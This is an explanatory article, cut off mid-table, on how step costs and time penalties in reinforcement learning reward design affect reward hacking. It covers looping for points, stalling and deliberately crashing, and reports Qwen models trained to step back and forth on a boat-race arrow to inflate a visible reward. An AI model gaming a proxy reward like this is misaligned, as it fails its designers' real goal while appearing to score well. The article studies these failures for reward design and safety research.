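# Time penalties and step costs in reward design, and how they affect reward hacking

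## Rewards, episodes and the ways to charge for time

A step cost, or time penalty, is a fixed negative reward that a reinforcement learning agent receives at every time step until its episode ends. Designers add one to make agents finish quickly, but it also affects which flaws in a reward an agent can exploit. Without a time penalty, an agent may collect points indefinitely and never complete its task. If the penalty is large, the agent may score highest by ending the episode immediately, before completing the task.

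Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. The software is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the environment's state, picks an action, and receives a number, called the reward, along with the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This approach assumes that a designer can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time, which Sutton and Barto (2018) call the reward hypothesis in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook.

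### One small maze

In an example five-by-five maze, the agent starts in one corner and moves one square per step. The exit is in the opposite corner. The shortest route takes 10 steps and a roundabout one takes 20. One square is a pit, and another holds a coin that reappears a few steps after the agent picks it up. The state consists of the agent's position, whether the coin is there and, if not, how soon it will return.

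An episode is one run through the maze, and it can end in two ways. Termination happens when an event in the task ends the episode, such as the agent reaching the exit or falling into the pit. Truncation happens when the episode reaches a time limit, say 100 steps, wherever the agent is. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, has a separate signal for each. The practice grid in the library's own tutorial, the Farama Foundation's *Create a Custom Environment*, terminates only when the agent reaches the target, and has a 300-step limit just to prevent endless episodes.

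Whether a time limit ends the episode affects the total penalty. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated and real robots to reach targets. In their main set-up, when the agent runs out of time, they move the arm to a new starting position, leave the target where it was and continue the same episode, so the penalties keep adding up. In their worked example, the agent receives −1 per step and −20 per reset, and has 100 steps per attempt. An agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a total of −385. If the first timeout had ended the episode, the total would have been −100.

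That total is the return: the sum of the rewards over an episode, which training tries to maximise. Designers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … up to the last step

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain sum.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to get out of a maze. The reward in the code is only a proxy reward for that goal, and reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that fails the designer's goal. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even when this loses the game. The same problem can arise in the maze if the designer adds a coin worth 0.1 to draw the agent towards an exit worth 1. If the agent can walk round a block of four squares and the coin reappears each time, 100 steps bring in 25 coins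 and an undiscounted return of 2.5, which is more than it would get by leaving at once. A loop like this, whose total reward is above zero, is called a positive circuit.

### Ways to charge for time

The returns below leave out the coin and the pit, and n is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the exit. Returns are undiscounted except in the discounting row. The last column is for an agent that wanders until a 100-step time limit ends the episode or, in the bottom row, wanders forever.

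| How time enters the reward | Return for reaching the exit | 10 steps | 20 steps | Never reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.01, exit worth 1 | 1 − 0.01 × (n − 1) | 0.91 | 0.81 | −1.00 |
| Step cost of 1, exit worth nothing extra | −n | −10 | −20 | −100 |
| Discounted exit reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ⁿ | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Success reward that falls with the step count | 1 − 0.9 × n/100 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0 |
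| Time limit alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No charge and no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small step cost, a discount and a falling success reward give nearly the same return to an agent that succeeds. They differ in their effect on an agent that fails, so a designer who tested only agents that reach the exit would hardly notice which one was in the code.

**Step cost.** The version with 0.01 comes from the Farama Foundation's tutorial, which offers it as a way "to encourage efficiency". The code pays 1 on the step that reaches the target and −0.01 on every other step, so the last step is free and the quick route earns 0.91, not 0.90. The version with −1 per step and no exit reward is what Sutton and Barto describe as the usual reward for a robot in a maze. Vasan and colleagues call it the minimum-time task, and their definition has a second half that matters as much as the −1: the episode terminates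 only at the goal. (Reversing the sign gives a survival bonus, a fixed positive reward for every step the episode continues.)

No single step cost of −0.01 helps the agent choose a direction, because the penalty is the same whether the agent has just moved towards the exit or away from it. The agent can learn only from the difference between whole episodes, which is why Vasan and colleagues classify a constant −1 as an extreme form of sparse reward. The Farama tutorial therefore seems too generous when it presents the small step cost as intermediate feedback that solves the problem of rewards arriving only at the very end.

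**Discounting.** A designer can also omit the step penalty and rely on the discount factor γ to favor faster solutions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, which is worth 0.86 if the agent arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. (The table follows Murphy's example and multiplies by γ once for every step. The formula for G above applies one factor fewer, which raises both values slightly but keeps the same ranking.) Murphy also interprets γ as the assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.99, this gives an expected length of about 100 steps. A designer who specifies only an exit reward and then trains with γ = 0.99 has therefore penalized delay, perhaps without meaning to.

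A step cost with discounting ranks all policies the same way as a discounted exit reward, but only if reaching the exit is the only way for an episode to end. With discounting, n steps at −1 each add up to −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.99 is 100γⁿ − 100. This is 100 times the discounted exit reward, minus 100, so the ranking doesn't change. The equivalence fails once the pit is put back, because a fall at step 3 then has the same return as an escape at step 3 under the step cost, while under the exit reward the fall earns nothing.

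Unlike discounting, an undiscounted step cost ranks policies by their average number of steps. For example, one route might always take 20 steps, while another takes 10 steps half the time and 40 the other half. Under the step cost, the first route is better because the second averages 25 steps. With discounting at γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the second route is better, at 0.18 against 0.12, because delaying an already late arrival reduces its discounted value only slightly.

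**A success reward can fall with the step count**, as it does in MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds. The Farama Foundation's *Empty*, the documentation page for MiniGrid's simplest room, gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (step_count / max_steps) for success and 0 for failure. The step limit, max_steps, varies by environment. The sample code in the foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* sets it to four times the square of the grid's side by default, which is 100 steps for a side of five. Success on the last step still gives a reward of 0.1, so a late success is always rewarded more than a failure.

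With a limit of 100 steps, each extra step takes 0.009 off the reward, close to the tutorial's 0.01, but only if the agent succeeds. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes MiniGrid rooms that contain lava, where walking into the lava and running out of time both end the episode with a reward of zero. An agent that cannot find the exit therefore gets the same reward whether it dies early or runs out of time. MiniWoB++ is a collection of small tasks on web pages. Its original reward similarly scales any positive score by the time left on a timer, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward*. The library also lets users choose a reward that ignores the time penalty.

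An environment can limit the number of steps without penalizing each one. MiniHack's *Reward Function* documents the default for custom levels of MiniHack, a set of environments derived from the dungeon game NetHack: +1 for reaching the staircase down, 0 otherwise, and a configurable step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, a 10-step route and a 20-step route both earn 1, but with a limit of 15, the 20-step route earns 0. The limit also changes how often an untrained agent reaches the exit by chance, and so how well it learns. MiniHack does subtract 0.01 when an action fails to advance the game's clock, as when the agent walks into a wall, but the default penalty for ordinary steps is zero.

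**No charge.** An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which *Exercise Solutions* reproduces, describes a robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times. Its return is the plain sum of these rewards. After a while, its designer sees no improvement. As the bottom row of the table shows, every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, whether it took 10 steps or 10,000, so the robot has no reason to get faster.

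### Discounting and losses

Discounting shrinks distant losses as well as the distant gains considered so far. *Exercise Solutions* shows that if the last reward is −1 and all the others are zero, the return is minus γ raised to the number of steps by which the loss is delayed. If falling into the pit gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, then, counting steps as in the table, a fall at step 10 is worth −0.90, at step 20 −0.82, and at step 100 −0.37. An agent that cannot avoid the fall therefore gets a higher return by delaying it.

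A step cost encourages an agent to take a loss sooner, whereas discounting encourages it to delay. At 0.01 per step, with the last step free as before, falling at step 10 gives a return of −1.09 and falling at step 20 gives −1.19. Both devices encourage an agent to reach a prize quickly, which is presumably why designers often treat them as interchangeable.

### A step cost in current use

Step costs are not confined to toy grids. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026), in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, trained an agent to guide Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes security properties of communication protocols, among them the Wi-Fi security standard WPA2. Tamarin's search can run for ever, because the problem it tackles is undecidable. The state is a set of logical constraints, an action applies one proof step to it, and the reward for the action is

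R = −(1 + βb + αt + τh)

The 1 is a plain step cost, which the team took over from AlphaProof, Google's system for proving mathematical theorems. The other terms make some steps dearer than others:

- b is a branching penalty, for steps that increase the number of proof methods the agent must then choose among.
- t is the wall-clock time that Tamarin needs to carry out the step, capped and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
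- h is a fixed penalty for a step that overran its time allowance and succeeded only on a longer retry.

The weights β, α and τ set how much each of these counts. A step that closes a branch of the search, or splits it into cases, incurs only the basic penalty of 1. The reward therefore penalizes both proof steps and computing time. Cosler and colleagues say they use the basic penalty because loops and diverging paths accumulate large negative rewards, so favoring short proofs also pushes the agent to finish.

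On the WPA2 properties that both the trained system and Tamarin's default heuristics could prove, the system's proofs had an average size of 34.8, against 903.7 for the heuristics. Heuristics written by human experts still did better on 5G AKA, the protocol by which phones and 5G networks authenticate each other, with an average of 73.3 against the system's 118.6. These figures don't isolate the effect of the step cost, because they compare an entire learning system with fixed heuristics. Time penalties are also unusually safe in Tamarin. A branch closes only when its constraints are contradictory or solved, and Tamarin checks the finished proof, so the agent has no equivalent of jumping into a pit to end the episode early.

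Many environments contain a pit or a coin, which makes three failures possible. Without a time penalty, an agent can circle for points, as a boat did in the racing game CoastRunners when it kept hitting the same targets and never finished the race. It can also stall. If the pit gives a reward of −1 and the exit gives +1, an agent that still falls in more often than it gets out averages less than zero, while standing on the first square earns zero. With a time penalty, an agent can end the episode early. If each step gives −1 and a pit with no penalty of its own is three steps from the start, falling into the pit returns −3, while reaching the exit returns −10.

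## How the size of a step cost decides which behaviour is best

At a step cost of 1, the agent in the maze does better to fall into the pit than to walk to the exit. At a step cost of 0.01 the order is reversed: an exit worth 1 that is ten steps away returns 0.90, and a pit three steps away with no penalty of its own returns −0.03. (From here on, the agent pays for its last step too.)

Most of this section is arithmetic to find which policy has the highest return. A learning algorithm may not find that policy, but training pushes towards it, so designers benefit from working it out beforehand.

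### When a constant changes nothing

A step cost is a constant added to every reward. In a task that never ends, this can't change which policy is best. If every reward falls by c, the return of every policy falls by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

A step cost of c = 0.01 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 lowers every policy's return by exactly 1. A policy that returned 5 now returns 4, and one that returned 3 now returns 2.

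Without discounting, the total reward in an endless task is often infinite, and theorists then compare policies by their average reward per step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, define this average as the limit, as t grows, of the expected total reward over the first t steps divided by t. A step cost of c lowers every policy's average by c, so the ranking again stays the same.

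The constant is also harmless if every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the maze's exit, but the episode always runs until step 100. A step cost of 0.01 then lowers every policy's undiscounted return by 1, so it doesn't encourage the agent to reach the exit sooner.

Shifting all rewards by a constant doesn't affect the optimal policy in endless or fixed-length tasks, but it can when the agent is able to end the task, as in a maze with an exit. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) states the rule without this exception, which Alexander and Hutter (2021) describe in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They consider a hypothetical agent that knows exactly how its environment assigns rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward,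 or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what this agent does, but the subtraction can matter once the agent can end the interaction. A player should never quit a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that pays a dollar less on each play, so always between −1 and 0.

Lowering every reward by the same amount may change an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no explicit way to quit. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, behaves differently when every reward falls by 1. Alexander and Hutter point to earlier work that explains why. The probabilities in AIXI's model of the world can add up to less than 1, and AIXI's behaviour makes sense if the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies.

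### What ending an episode is worth

Reinforcement learning theory treats a finished episode as one that goes on for ever in a final state where every reward is zero. This makes the effect of a step cost easy to isolate. If the agent kept paying c in that final state, the cost would be the same for every policy and would change nothing. It doesn't keep paying, so termination saves it all the later charges. Measured at the last step, the saving is

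γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = γc/(1 − γ)

For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 this comes to 0.99, or to c/(1 − γ) = 1.00 if the last step has no step cost, as in the Farama Foundation's tutorial grid. In a task that can end, a step cost is therefore equivalent to a harmless constant plus a bonus for terminating, which the agent receives whether it reaches the goal or crashes. Potential-based shaping, which adds reward in a way designed to leave the best policy unchanged, would cancel exactly this bonus at the end.

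The bonus for ending the episode can be as large as the rewards the designer set. If the exit is worth 1 and the pit −1, a step cost of 0.01 adds a bonus of 0.99 to both. Compared with wandering for ever, the exit is then effectively worth 1.99 and the pit −0.01, so the pit is still very slightly worse than wandering. A step cost of 0.02 raises the bonus to 1.98, which makes the pit effectively worth 0.98, so an agent that can't find the exit should jump in.

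The discount factor γ matters as much as the step cost c. At c = 0.01, the bonus for terminating is 0.09 for γ = 0.9, 0.99 for γ = 0.99 and 9.99 for γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent look further ahead therefore makes this bonus about ten times as large, even if the reward is unchanged.

These figures compare ending the episode now with never ending it. An agent that would otherwise finish seven steps later avoids only seven step costs by ending now, a total of about 0.07 at c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. So the same step cost can be safe for an agent that knows the way but dangerous for one that doesn't.

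With a survival bonus, the signs reverse, and the agent loses the same amount by ending the episode. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes both cases as a hidden bias in the standard practice of setting the value after termination to zero. If rewards are always negative, zero is better than anything the agent could get by continuing, so end points look too good, and if rewards are always positive, they look too bad. Calling this a bias seems right when the designer didn't choose the sign of the reward deliberately, but in a maze where the agent can end the episode only by reaching the exit, the step cost is there to produce this effect.

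*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or human feedback, includes a task where the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one version the reward is +1 on every step, so the agent does best to keep going as long as possible. In the other it is −1, so the agent does best to end the episode at once. An algorithm that assigns a negative reward to everything will do well on the second version and badly on the first, whether or not it has learned anything about the task.

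*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports a controlled comparison of reward functions on larger tasks, using GAIL, a method that rewards an agent for behaving like a recorded expert. With all-positive rewards, the agent failed in every environment and its episodes always ran to the time limit. All-negative rewards worked well in two environments, Empty and DoorKey, where the only way to terminate is to complete the task. In environments with other ways to terminate, all-negative rewards led to shorter episodes than the paper's proposed "neutral" rewards but also a lower success rate, so someone comparing only episode lengths would have chosen the less successful agent.

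*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) gives one example, a simulated pendulum whose controller minimised a running cost in episodes that could end early. Early termination created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds to avoid further costs. The paper says earlier work had not stressed this danger enough.

Sometimes nobody chooses the constant, because the system learns its reward from people's judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better. A common assumption is that people favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If both clips last 50 steps, adding 1 to every reward adds 50 to both sums and doesn't change the comparison, so the data can't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes a similar point about a quantity that such systems can learn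 and then use as a reward. In tasks of varying length, the arbitrary constant can decide whether termination is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to add the zero-reward final state to the task explicitly.

Clips in which the episode ends early carry information about the constant, because it counts only for the steps before the end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this by removing pairs that contained such clips from a set of human judgements. Performance dropped severely under the summed-reward model but was unaffected under an alternative model based on regret. Researchers often avoid the problem by forcing every episode to the same length. The paper advises them to explain what bias this introduces, since an agent in a fixed-length episode can't gain or lose anything by ending it.

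### Russell and Norvig's grid world

The best-known illustration of how the best policy changes with the step cost comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. An agent starts at the bottom left of a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square is an exit worth +1, the square directly below it is an exit worth −1, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall or the edge, it stays put. Rewards are not discounted, and every square other than the exits gives the same reward, −0.04 by default. An agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps therefore earns a total reward of 0.6.

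Because the agent can slip, it must weigh the time a safe route takes against the risk of ending up in the −1 exit on a short one. The table gives the best policy for several step rewards, using the thresholds printed in the third edition. A step reward of −0.04 is a step cost of 0.04.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
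| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round, but accept some risk in the two squares beside the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

The table has gaps because Russell and Norvig show only four ranges besides the default. They mention six other policies that are best for some value of the step reward, and leave the reader to find them.

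The no-risk policy is the best possible behaviour at a step cost of 0.01, though it might make the agent look broken. The agent pushes against the interior wall in the square to the left of the −1 exit, and against the bottom edge in the square below the exit. It stays where it is most of the time, until a sideways slip carries it somewhere safe.

At the other extreme, the agent walks into the −1 exit on purpose. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) show the best move for every square. From most of the bottom row the agent goes right and then up into −1, while along the top row it still goes to +1, which is closer. The notes are wrong in claiming that an agent immediately beside the −1 exit should still head for +1 whenever the step reward is below −1.6284, because this is better on average. That can't hold for arbitrarily large step costs, since the −1 exit is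 one move away and the +1 exit is two. Solving the equations for that square shows that the best move switches to the −1 exit once the step reward falls below about −1.65. Gao's move is therefore right just below the printed threshold but wrong below about −1.65, and the printed threshold is also slightly off.

The best behaviour changes abruptly at a step reward of zero because there is no discounting. Any positive step reward adds up to an infinite total if the agent never leaves, which is more than any exit can give. Russell and Norvig call a policy improper if it isn't guaranteed to reach an exit, and recommend discounting partly because improper policies can make the standard solution methods fail. With γ = 0.99 and reliable moves, an agent next to the +1 exit would do better to stay only if the step reward exceeded 0.01.

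A deadline can have the same effect as a large step cost. In the chapter's example, an agent is in the third square of the bottom row. If it has three steps left, it has to go straight up past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1, but with 100 steps left it has time to go left and take the safe route.

A step cost is large or small only relative to the other rewards in the task. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found that a step cost of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a penalty of 1 produce the same target policy for this grid as the usual 0.04, 1 and 1. They also generated about 10 million random reward functions, giving each square its own reward between −1 and 1, and about 5,000 of them (0.05%) made the target policy optimal. This is a much harsher test than choosing one step cost, because giving every square a random reward is bound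 to make some squares worth lingering in.

### Finishing, looping or crashing

In Russell and Norvig's grid, the agent gains from going round in circles only if the step reward is positive. Many real reward functions contain a loop that earns positive reward, so the designer needs a step cost high enough to make looping unattractive but low enough to keep the agent from quitting.

Consider a task with a 200-step limit and no discounting. Finishing takes 20 steps and earns 10 points. Each circuit of a loop takes 4 steps and earns 1 point, so an agent that loops until the limit earns 50. The agent can also crash at step 2, which loses 1 point and ends the episode. The last row of the table is for a less capable agent, which finishes in 20 steps half the time and otherwise runs to the limit without scoring. On average it earns 5 points in 110 steps.

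| Behaviour | Return at step cost c | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop until the limit | 50 − 200c | 50 | 30 | −10 | −90 |
| Finish | 10 − 20c | 10 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Crash | −1 − 2c | −1 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Try, and finish half the time | 5 − 110c | 5 | −6 | −28 | −72 |

With no step cost, an agent that can finish reliably does best to loop. Finishing is better than looping when 10 − 20c is greater than 50 − 200c, which happens when the step cost c is above 40/180, or 0.222. Crashing is better than finishing when −1 − 2c is greater than 10 − 20c, which happens when c is above 11/18, or 0.611. Finishing is therefore best between 0.222 and 0.611, and crashing, the behaviour made famous by a wolf-and-sheep game, is best above 0.611. A small step cost, such as the 0.01 common in grid worlds, would not stop the looping here.

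For the less capable agent, no step cost makes trying best. Trying beats looping only when c exceeds 45/90, or 0.5, but crashing beats trying as soon as c exceeds 6/108, or 0.056. Looping is best up to a step cost of 0.258, and crashing is best above that.

The agent has to succeed about 89% of the time for any step cost to make trying the best choice. If it succeeds with probability p, it earns 10p points on average and takes 200 − 180p steps. The step cost most favourable to trying is 0.258, where looping and crashing tie at about −1.5. Looping scores higher than crashing below that value, and lower above it. At 0.258, trying matches them when p is about 0.887.

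This is a problem for designers because an agent rarely succeeds early in training. A step cost of 0.3 looks well chosen for a fully trained agent, but it makes crashing the best option for one that still fails half the time. The example assumes that every failed attempt runs for the full 200 steps. If failures ended sooner, the agent would lose less reward by trying.

### The break-even step cost

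All these thresholds come from one formula. The return of any fixed policy is a straight line in the step cost:

return = A − cN

A is the expected total of all the other rewards, and N is the expected number of steps. An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* uses this as a hint for finding every threshold in the grid world. Two policies earn the same return where their lines cross. Writing 1 for the longer behaviour and 2 for the shorter one, the break-even step cost is

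c* = (A₁ − A₂) / (N₁ − N₂)

The threshold c* is the number of extra points the longer behaviour earns, divided by the number of extra steps it takes. The longer behaviour is better when the step cost is below c*, and the shorter one is better when it is above. For the exit and the pit at the start, c* is 1/7, or 0.143. If the longer behaviour earns fewer points, c* is negative and the shorter one is better at any step cost. If both take the same number of steps, the lines are parallel and no step cost can change their order, as in the fixed-length case.

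The formula also shows whether any step cost makes finishing the best behaviour. Finishing instead of crashing earns 11 extra points for 18 extra steps, or 0.611 per step. Looping instead of finishing earns 40 extra points for 180 extra steps, or 0.222 per step. Because the first rate is higher than the second, any step cost between them makes finishing best. For the agent that succeeds half the time, trying to finish instead of crashing earns only 0.056 per extra step, while looping instead of trying earns 0.5, so no step cost makes trying best. A designer can make this check for any three behaviours before training.

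Longer time limits raise the step cost needed to stop a loop, but only up to a point. In the example, finishing becomes better than looping at a step cost of 0.188 with a limit of 100 steps, 0.222 with 200 and 0.245 with 1,000. This threshold approaches 0.25, the loop's reward per step before the step cost is subtracted. Above 0.25, every circuit of the loop loses points, so no time limit can make it worth repeating.

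With discounting, A becomes the expected discounted total of the other rewards, and a behaviour that lasts n steps counts as (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) steps instead of n. At γ = 0.99, the range of step costs in which finishing is best moves from 0.222–0.611 to 0.191–0.570. The lower end falls because most of the loop's points arrive late, so discounting shrinks them. The upper end falls because discounting also shrinks the prize for finishing, but hardly changes the crash penalty, which comes so soon.

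The grid world's −0.0221 threshold can serve as a check on the formula. It marks the point where caution stops paying in the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit. The agent wants to get to the square on its left, and has two ways to do it:

- It can push against the bottom edge and wait to slip left, which happens with probability 0.1 per step. This takes 10 steps on average and carries no risk.
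- It can head left. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, slips into the −1 exit with probability 0.1 and goes nowhere with probability 0.1. This takes 1.11 steps on average, and one time in nine the agent ends up in the −1 exit.

Caution takes 8.89 extra steps, but it avoids a one-in-nine chance of getting −1 instead of V, the expected return from the square on the left. Avoiding that risk is worth (V + 1)/9. Dividing this by 8.89 gives a break-even step cost of c = (V + 1)/80. V also depends on the step cost. An agent that takes no risks always reaches +1 eventually, and solving the grid's equations shows that it needs 10.31 steps on average from that square, so V = 1 − 10.31c. Substituting this into the break-even equation gives c = 2/90.31, or 0.0221, as printed.

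That calculation was possible because the grid has nine ordinary squares and the textbook gives every probability. In a larger task, the designer has to estimate A and N from trial runs, and can do so only for behaviours that someone has already noticed. The comparison therefore leaves out any loop or early exit that nobody has found.

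## Agents that circle for points when time is free

The boat race CoastRunners is the best-known case of an agent finding a scoring loop that nobody had noticed. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the company had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect progress towards the finish. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

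The lagoon is a positive circuit, a loop that earns net reward each time the agent completes it. A step cost makes circling there a net loss only if it exceeds the points earned per step. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) points out that without discounting or a time limit, the total reward from such a circuit is infinite, so the agent should never finish, however large the reward for finishing.

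### Would a time penalty have stopped the boat?

OpenAI reports no run with a time penalty. It suggests addressing the problem by learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback on the agent's behaviour, and training on many similar games. The claim that a step cost would have made the boat finish is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends on the values in the break-even formula.

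Suppose human players finish the race with a score of 100 and the circling agent scores 120. Circling earns 20 extra points, so the break-even step cost is 20 divided by the number of extra steps. The table shows the total penalty for a boat that finishes, which is that step cost multiplied by the length of the race.

| Length of the circling run | Break-even penalty over one race | Return for finishing at that penalty |
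|---|---|---|
| Same as the race | None exists | – |
| 1.1 times the race | 200 | −100 |
| 1.2 times the race | 100 | 0 |
| 2 times the race | 20 | 80 |
| 5 times the race | 5 | 95 |

If a circling run lasts at least twice as long as a race, a modest time penalty is enough to favour finishing. If it lasts less than 1.2 times as long, the circling boat scores faster than the racing boat, and any step cost high enough to favour finishing makes the return for finishing negative. An agent would then get a higher return by ending the run early, if the game allowed it. If every run lasts equally long, no step cost can help. OpenAI's post gives neither the length of the race nor the length of the agent's runs, so we can't tell from it which row applies.

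An agent also can't learn that finishing is better until it has finished a few times. If every run lasts until the time limit, a step cost lowers every score equally, and circling in the lagoon is still the best thing the agent has tried. A time penalty could well have worked in CoastRunners, but only if the race ended at the finish line, circling took much longer than racing, and the agent sometimes finished.

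### A boat race that no step cost can fix

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a miniature version of CoastRunners. The boat should go clockwise round a small track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. It can also earn points by stepping back and forth on a single arrow. A score hidden from the agent measures clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

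The boat race already has a step cost, because every environment in the suite gives −1 per step by default. Leike and colleagues include this cost to encourage the agent to finish sooner. But a boat race episode lasts 100 steps whatever the boat does, so the step cost takes 100 points from every policy and can't change how the policies rank.

A map in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows a ring of eight squares, with an arrow on every second square and the boat starting in a corner just before one of them. Each arrow earns 3 points and each step loses 1. A lap takes 8 steps and crosses 4 arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping onto an arrow and back takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both come to 0.5 points per step, or 50 over the episode. The two behaviours also earn the same reward at every step (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so no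 step cost, discount factor or time limit can separate them.

A step cost would help here only if the designer ended the episode when the boat completed a lap. Before subtracting the step cost, a lap would then earn 12 points in 8 steps, and going back and forth until the limit would earn 150 in 100 steps. The two strategies would score equally at a step cost of (150 − 12)/(100 − 8), or 1.5, so the suite's default of 1 would still be too low.

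Both behaviours earn the same reward, so an agent that starts going back and forth has no reason to stop. A behaviour that uses two squares is also easier to find by chance than one that uses eight. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on the visible reward discovers the exploit by itself. The experiments had to start from well-behaved agents, so these were trained on the hidden score instead.

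Language models learn the same behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Models of every size ended up stepping back and forth on one arrow. For the two largest, the visible reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0. None of the models had shown such a gap before this training.

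Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, and describe completing laps as the globally optimal policy that the models never tried. Laps are optimal for the hidden score, but not for the visible reward. The limit of 50 steps allows at most 25 points by either method, so a model already earning 22 could gain at most 3 more by switching to laps. Better exploration might let a model discover laps, but the visible reward would give it no reason to keep doing them.

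Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without further training, showing them the grid and the possible moves but not the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with a hidden score of 48.42 and a visible reward of 24.07. GPT-5-mini averaged a hidden score of 12.66 and a visible reward of 9.43, and in one episode got stuck between two squares after step 36. Çağatan and Zhao count this as an exploit, but GPT-5-mini earned much less visible reward than the model that did the task properly, so confusion seems at least as good an explanation. Some of the failures came from not knowing the task. When another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

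### Circuits made by human trainers

A game designer created the circuit in CoastRunners by accident, and people who train agents by hand can create one too by giving more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone studied agents rewarded only by a person who watches them and presses one key for +1 and another for −1. In data from earlier experiments, 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a car out of a valley, a standard test called mountain car. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

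Agents are likely to circle for points when taking longer carries no penalty. If a trainer praises every step towards the goal but only sometimes punishes a step away from it, the agent can move back and forth and receive more praise than punishment. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving praise.

Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car. They modeled the rewards that 19 trainers had given and trained new agents on each model, using discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, the agents for all 19 models performed as badly as possible, using all 400 steps of every episode without getting out of the valley. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more of the trainer's predicted reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched the agents for five of the models, and all five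 were moving in circuits.

The trainers in that data were teaching agents to maximize only immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for agents that also took future reward into account. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in which people trained agents live. They recruited the trainers online and randomly assigned each one to an agent with one of five discount factors. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times, or after 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained.

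As an illustration, the third column below gives the value of circling forever at an average reward of 0.5 per step. The last column compares how often agents reached the goal all five times with the rate at a discount factor of 0.

| Discount factor | Trainers | Value of the circuit | Full success, compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 1.7 | No significant difference (p = 0.44) |
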